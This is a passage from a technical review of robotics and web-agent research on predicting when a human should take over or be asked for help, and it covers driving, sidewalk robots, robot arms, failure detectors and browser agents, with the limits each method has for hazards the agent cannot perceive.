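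Steering ranged from −1 to 1, and a squared difference above 0.0025 counted as unsafe. This threshold corresponds to a difference of 0.05, or 2.5% of the full range. About 22% of the first training images were unsafe by this standard.

Whenever the second network flagged an image, the expert drove. With this help, even a driving network trained only to imitate recorded examples drove perfectly on three new tracks. The expert was in control 7.1% of the time on empty tracks and 10.8% in traffic. Zhang and Cho then used the flags to choose which images the expert should label, and retrained both networks. After three rounds, the driving network no longer needed the expert. A version that predicted disagreement one second ahead, which would give a person some warning before having to take over, gave similar results.

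The comparison covered only steering, so an image counted as safe if the expert and the driving network steered the same way, even if the expert braked behind a stopped car and the driving network did not. The network still learned to flag images with other cars, as well as sharp curves, probably because the expert often steered around slower traffic.

The predictor's input was values computed inside the driving network, so it could use only what that network had extracted from the image. Zhang and Cho had also trained the driving network to report lanes and nearby cars, which probably kept this information available. The expert had extra information, such as the distance to the car in front, but the camera showed these things at least roughly. The experiment therefore has no case like the ambulance, which the network would have had no way to tell from a van.

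*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) uses human takeovers to set a threshold on the agent's own uncertainty. A person takes over a car whenever it enters a situation she considers unsafe, and a program records how much the outputs of several driving networks differ at that moment. The average of the last quarter of these values becomes the risk threshold. Kelly and colleagues state that the person has information the networks lack, but the measure uses only what the networks perceive, so their outputs may all match when the car is about to drive past an ambulance. Including takeovers where the outputs match would lower the threshold and cause more alarms everywhere, without making ambulances stand out.

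*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) shows that uncertainty estimates do not match the expert's interventions in simulated driving. Its method trains the robot to imitate the expert's rule for intervening. This can catch errors the robot makes confidently, if something in its input distinguishes them.

### Learning from takeovers on a sidewalk

People who test robots outdoors already record when a safety monitor switches off the autonomous mode. *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) used these events, called disengagements, as training labels. A person with a remote control followed a small robot along sidewalks and disengaged it when it hit an obstacle, drove into the street or turned into a driveway, or was about to do so. Over six hours and 17.4 kilometres, the person disengaged it 1,926 times, about once every nine metres.

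The network receives a camera image and a planned sequence of steering commands. For each step, it predicts the probability that the autonomous mode will be off. The robot searches for the sequence with the lowest total probability, carries out the first command and plans again. Because the commands are part of the input, the robot can use the prediction to choose a better action, whereas a blind-spot predictor can only signal that the existing policy needs help.

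Disengagements made up only about 5.5% of the data, so Kahn and colleagues balanced the training examples to make half of them end in a disengagement. When a disengagement cut a sequence short, they filled the remaining steps with random commands and labeled those steps as disengaged too. This assumes that no later action would have rescued the robot, a stronger assumption than in the 2020 blind-spot paper, where the added labels follow the agent's own policy.

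On 2.3 kilometres of new sidewalk, the robot travelled an average of 87.5 metres between disengagements, compared with 13.4 metres for a network that imitated the recorded driving and 2.0 metres for an earlier reinforcement learning method. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the competing methods exactly, partly because many such methods add random steering during data collection.

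They also tested whether more data would help by running the robot twice over another 1.3 kilometres of sidewalk and training it on the first pass before the second. The average distance between disengagements rose from 101 to 218 metres, or from about 13 disengagements per pass to 6. Because both passes covered the same sidewalk, the result is only weak evidence of how much the robot would improve elsewhere.

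Each of the three reasons for disengaging the robot was usually visible in the image, but wet cement that looks like dry pavement would not be. If one stretch of pavement in 200 were wet cement, the predicted risk would rise slightly for every command that kept the robot on the pavement. The planner compares commands with one another, so a small increase shared by all of these commands would not change its choice. The robot would drive into the cement, and a person's repeated disengagements would barely affect its later behavior.

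### A simulation-trained arm that learns when it needs correcting

*TRANSIC* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the closest physical counterpart to the blind-spot experiments. A robot arm learns a policy in simulation, and people then correct it as it works in the real world. The system learns from these corrections when the policy needs correcting and how to change its action.

The arm had to perform four steps in assembling a small square table: pushing the tabletop into a corner to hold it in place, picking up a leg, inserting the leg into its hole, and screwing it in. For each step, a first policy trained with reinforcement learning in a simulator that gave it information a real robot would lack, such as exact object positions and contact forces. A second policy then learned to imitate 10,000 of the first policy's successful runs using only what the real robot could measure: its joint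 positions and a cloud of 768 points showing the surfaces in front of it.

Jiang and colleagues ran this second policy on the real arm. As the arm moved step by step, a program prompted the operator to decide whether to intervene. If she did, she moved the arm with a handheld controller until she returned control to the policy. Because the arm waited for her answer, this largely avoided the reaction delays that make takeovers of a moving car hard to label.

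Two networks learn from the records, and both receive the observation and the original policy's proposed action. The residual policy predicts how the operator would change the arm's position, and the gate predicts whether she would intervene. When the arm works alone, it follows its original policy and adds the predicted change only if the gate predicts an intervention.

The table shows how much data each task required and the success rates in 20 real trials per task. In the last column, a person decided when to apply the learned change.

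| Task | Runs with corrections | Corrections | Original policy | With learned gate | With human gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilise tabletop | 20 | 62 | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| Reach and grasp leg | 100 | 434 | 60% | 95% | 95% |
| Insert leg | 90 | 489 | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Screw in leg | 17 | 58 | 35% | 85% | 85% |

The average success rate rose from 34% to 81% with 1,043 corrections in total. The paper says dozens of corrections were enough, but this is true for only two of the four tasks. A quarter of the data raised the average to 54%, so the first corrections helped more, on average, than later ones.

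Other ways of using corrections did much worse. HG-DAgger, which trains only on the actions people take during interventions, averaged 43%. Intervention weighted regression, which also trains on the robot's own actions but gives the human ones more weight, averaged 46%. Jiang and colleagues found that both tended to erase what the policy had learned in simulation. Randomising the simulator and its images, without corrections, gave 36%. The best method that learned only from demonstrations on the real robot reached 23%. Keeping the original policy and adding a separate network therefore helped here. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had proposed the same arrangement for blind spots, although their added network is used only to decide when the agent should ask for help.

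Removing the gate lowered success on the screwing task from 85% to 55%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a single network trained on all steps would learn to predict almost no change, because operators intervened at only about 20% of them.

Replacing the learned gate with a person produced one more success in 80 trials, which suggests that the gate had nearly all the information it needed for these tasks. Half of the insertion attempts still failed when a person chose when to apply corrections, which indicates that the remaining failures at insertion came mostly from the movements. But Jiang and colleagues did not measure how often the gate missed a needed correction or allowed an unnecessary one, and an unnecessary adjustment on a tabletop may do no harm.

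To simulate operator mistakes, another test added random errors to the movements in the recorded corrections, which lowered the average success rate from 81% to 76%. The test did not cover operators who intervened without good reason or failed to intervene.

Jiang and colleagues came close to testing a hazard that the robot cannot perceive. They created five exaggerated differences between simulation and reality, one of which was friction tape stuck to the tabletop. The robot's point cloud shows shapes, so it does not directly reveal how rough a surface is. The other four differences were noisy camera data, a less accurate controller, a shorter gripper, and a light bulb in place of the table leg. With their method, the robot succeeded 77% of the time on average across the five settings, compared with 18% for intervention weighted regression.

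However, every tabletop in the friction test had the tape, so the robot only had to learn that pushing this tabletop required a different movement, not to tell rough tabletops from smooth ones. If half of the tabletops had tape but looked the same to the robot as the others, the right correction would vary between identical observations. The gate has no memory of its own, so before a push it would have to open for both kinds or for neither. After the push, the tabletop's position might reveal the difference and the robot could try again, which is acceptable with a table but would be too late with an ambulance.

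TRANSIC therefore works best on blind spots where one new action is acceptable in every real state that produces the same observation. If the right action depends on something the robot cannot perceive, the robot needs to ask a person, and TRANSIC gives it no way to do so.

### Which moment to label

A takeover usually lasts several steps, and it matters which of them count as positive examples. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, 2026), a robot learns to stack trays, insert a marker into a groove and stack cups from about 55 demonstrations per task. A person then watches eight to ten runs per task and nudges the arm when necessary. A gate learns to recognise the five steps before each correction and ignores the steps during it. Its inputs are image features, the joint positions and the robot's next action.

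Singh and colleagues compared this with a gate that had learned from the steps during corrections. In ten runs without a person, that gate never opened. It had learned to recognize situations that a person had already changed, which did not occur when the robot worked alone. The gate trained on earlier steps opened in all ten runs. This shows that it could react to unassisted behavior, but does not show that it opened at the right moments.

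A test on separate runs gives a better idea of that. For marker insertion, the gate had an AUC of 0.85, so it usually scored steps just before a correction higher than other steps. But it caught only 17 of 36 corrections. Only 3.7% of steps came just before a correction, and the gate's average precision across thresholds was about 14%, so most of its alarms were false. False alarms do little harm if an alarm only allows the robot to adjust its own movement, but they would be a much bigger problem if each one interrupted a person.

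With the gate, the robot learned its own adjustments by trial and error, based on task success, and could adjust only in the directions in which people had moved the arm. The average success rate rose from 33% to 75%, with 12 trials per task. Copying the person's corrections directly gave 31%, and on the tray task it succeeded 3 times, compared with 7 for the original policy. The corrections were therefore more useful for learning when and in which directions to adjust than as actions to copy.

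The gate also depends on who supervised the robot, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. A supervisor who steps in early gives positive labels to situations where a more patient one would not intervene. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), features of the robot's motion were enough to predict many corrections, especially those made in the middle of a movement. Late corrections were harder to predict, partly because there were few examples. A predictor like this can learn which movements make people step in, but it cannot detect a danger in the surroundings that leaves the robot's motion unchanged.

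### Extending an intervention into the future

A person who intervenes early keeps the robot out of the situations it needs to learn about, as happened with corrections in Catcher. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) addresses this by labeling predicted states. In the driving simulator it uses, a display shows the path the car would follow over the next second (ten steps) if it kept repeating its proposed action. If the path leads to a crash or off the road, the person takes control.

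Each intervention then produces several training examples. If the car was about to go straight into a parked lorry and the person steered left, the method assumes that steering left would also have been better at each of the next few predicted positions. It trains the policy with the loss

−log σ(β log π(a⁺ | s) − β log π(a⁻ | s)),

where a⁺ is the person's action, a⁻ the car's rejected action, s a predicted state and β a fixed positive number. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss becomes smaller as the policy makes the person's action more likely relative to the rejected one. A second loss trains the policy to copy what the person did while in control.

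How far to extend the label is a compromise. Cai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the gap between the person's expected reward and the agent's is at most of the order

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist.

Here ε measures how well the policy fits the labels, δ_pref how far the labels differ from what the person would have chosen in the predicted states, and δ_dist how far the labeled states differ from those the agent visits. Extending the label over more steps reduces δ_dist, because it covers more of the places the car would go, but increases δ_pref, because steering left may be wrong by the time the car has passed the lorry. In the driving experiments, the best choice was four steps, or 0.4 seconds.

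With a real person supervising, training took 10,000 steps and about 12 minutes. The person drove for 2,900 of these steps. The car then completed 76% of test drives by itself, compared with 95% for the human expert. The best competing method reached 46%, although the person had driven for 4,900 steps. In separate tests with a program as the expert, the method reached 81% with the extra labels on predicted states and 42% when it only copied the expert's actions, so the labels account for much of the gain.

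This method changes the policy itself, whereas the 2020 blind-spot method extends labels forward to train a separate predictor. If the car's input, a list of 259 sensor values in these experiments, doesn't distinguish ambulances from vans, the policy again has to treat them alike. Because the method learns only from interventions, passing many vans without an intervention would not counteract even one for an ambulance.

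The display does not solve this either, because a person who has not noticed the ambulance would see a safe path. The display shows where the car will go, and a simplified version of the prediction assumes all other traffic stands still.

All of these experiments took place in simulation. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) uses a similar preview on real robot arms, with a headset-style display that shows the proposed motion in the physical workspace. When a person takes over, the method pairs the robot's unexecuted plan with the correction the person carried out from the same position. This comparison is more reliable than one based on predicted positions, but it produces no labels for the places the robot would have reached without the person.

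### Predicting task failure

Failure detectors are neural networks that learn to recognise runs that will fail. They learn from a record of whether each run succeeded, made by a person or an automatic test, and do not need judgements of individual actions. Much of the recent work concerns vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements.

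*SAFE* (2025) converts the values computed inside such a model into a single score for the likelihood of failure. Its detector learns from successful and failed runs on some tasks and then has to work on others. According to the paper, this is possible because the internal values contain information about success and failure that is similar across tasks. *SAFE* sets the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a separate set of runs to limit the rate of false alarms. This limit depends on later runs resembling that set, an assumption that fails when a robot meets something new.

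*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two warning signals. The first detects failures early but is less accurate than the second. It works best when the robot keeps retrying the same action or falls back on a default movement that does not fit the situation. Only the combination worked reliably across both real and simulated tasks. It matched or outperformed detectors that require much more computation, and it uses little enough to run while the robot is moving.

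Both signals seem well suited to a visibly struggling robot, but a robot with a blind spot may look entirely competent. If it wets an electrical socket while placing a cup on a shelf, the run counts as a success, and the detector learns to treat this behavior as fine. A detector that uses the model's internal values also cannot recover a feature that the cameras never recorded. It might help when the cameras recorded the feature but the policy has learned to ignore it, provided the internal values still contain it.

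A failure detector can react to a hidden hazard once its effects become visible. If a robot is holding a cup with an invisible film of oil on it, the camera will eventually show the cup slipping, and the robot may still have time to put it down. But if the first visible effect is the harm itself, the warning comes too late to prevent it.

### Predicting when a user will interrupt a web agent

Programs that operate a web browser for a user also need to determine when to involve a person. Confirming every step is tiresome for the user, but an agent that never asks may make mistakes, such as buying the wrong ticket. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) trains a model to predict when a user is likely to intervene and builds it into a browser extension called PlowPilot, so that the agent asks for help only when an intervention is likely.

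The study first collected interactions from 20 people and grouped them by how they worked with the agent. The same people were then invited to try the extension, with a prediction model for each person's group. They rated it 36.8% higher than an existing collaborative agent, on average across six measures. Both systems used the same program to carry out the steps, so the difference probably came from the timing of the requests.

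These ratings measure how well the agent fits the way its users like to work, not how many harmful actions the requests prevented. The participants had also supplied the original data, so the results could be worse for new users.

Grouping users makes sense for this purpose because many interruptions express a preference. One person may want to choose a flight herself, while another is happy with any flight below a certain price. An interruption based on such a preference does not mean that the agent was about to do something unacceptable. Grouping could be harmful when the goal is to find blind spots, because if one group of users never notices that a subscription renews automatically, a model trained on that group will learn not to ask at that point.

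The browser also doesn't show much of what users know. A user may interrupt a hotel booking because a colleague has just phoned to cancel the meeting. The page looks the same as it would for any other booking, so a model that has access only to the page and the agent's actions cannot tell that this booking is different. The model could learn that people often interrupt before a payment and ask the user before every payment, which is the same solution as flagging every large white vehicle.

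Whether a robot should ask for help also depends on what the person can do about the problem. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) uses records of how helpful past interventions were and how well the robot progressed by itself to train the robot to alert its supervisor when an intervention is likely to improve the outcome. In real-time missions, this made exploration more efficient, reduced unnecessary alerts and helped novices without making experts perform worse.

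This target is closer to the decision an agent with a blind-spot predictor has to make, because it accounts for whether the person can help. But it still relies on past outcomes. If supervisors repeatedly failed to notice a hazard after an alert, the records would show that calling them there had not helped. The robot would then learn to stop calling, even though a supervisor who knew what to look for might have prevented the harm.
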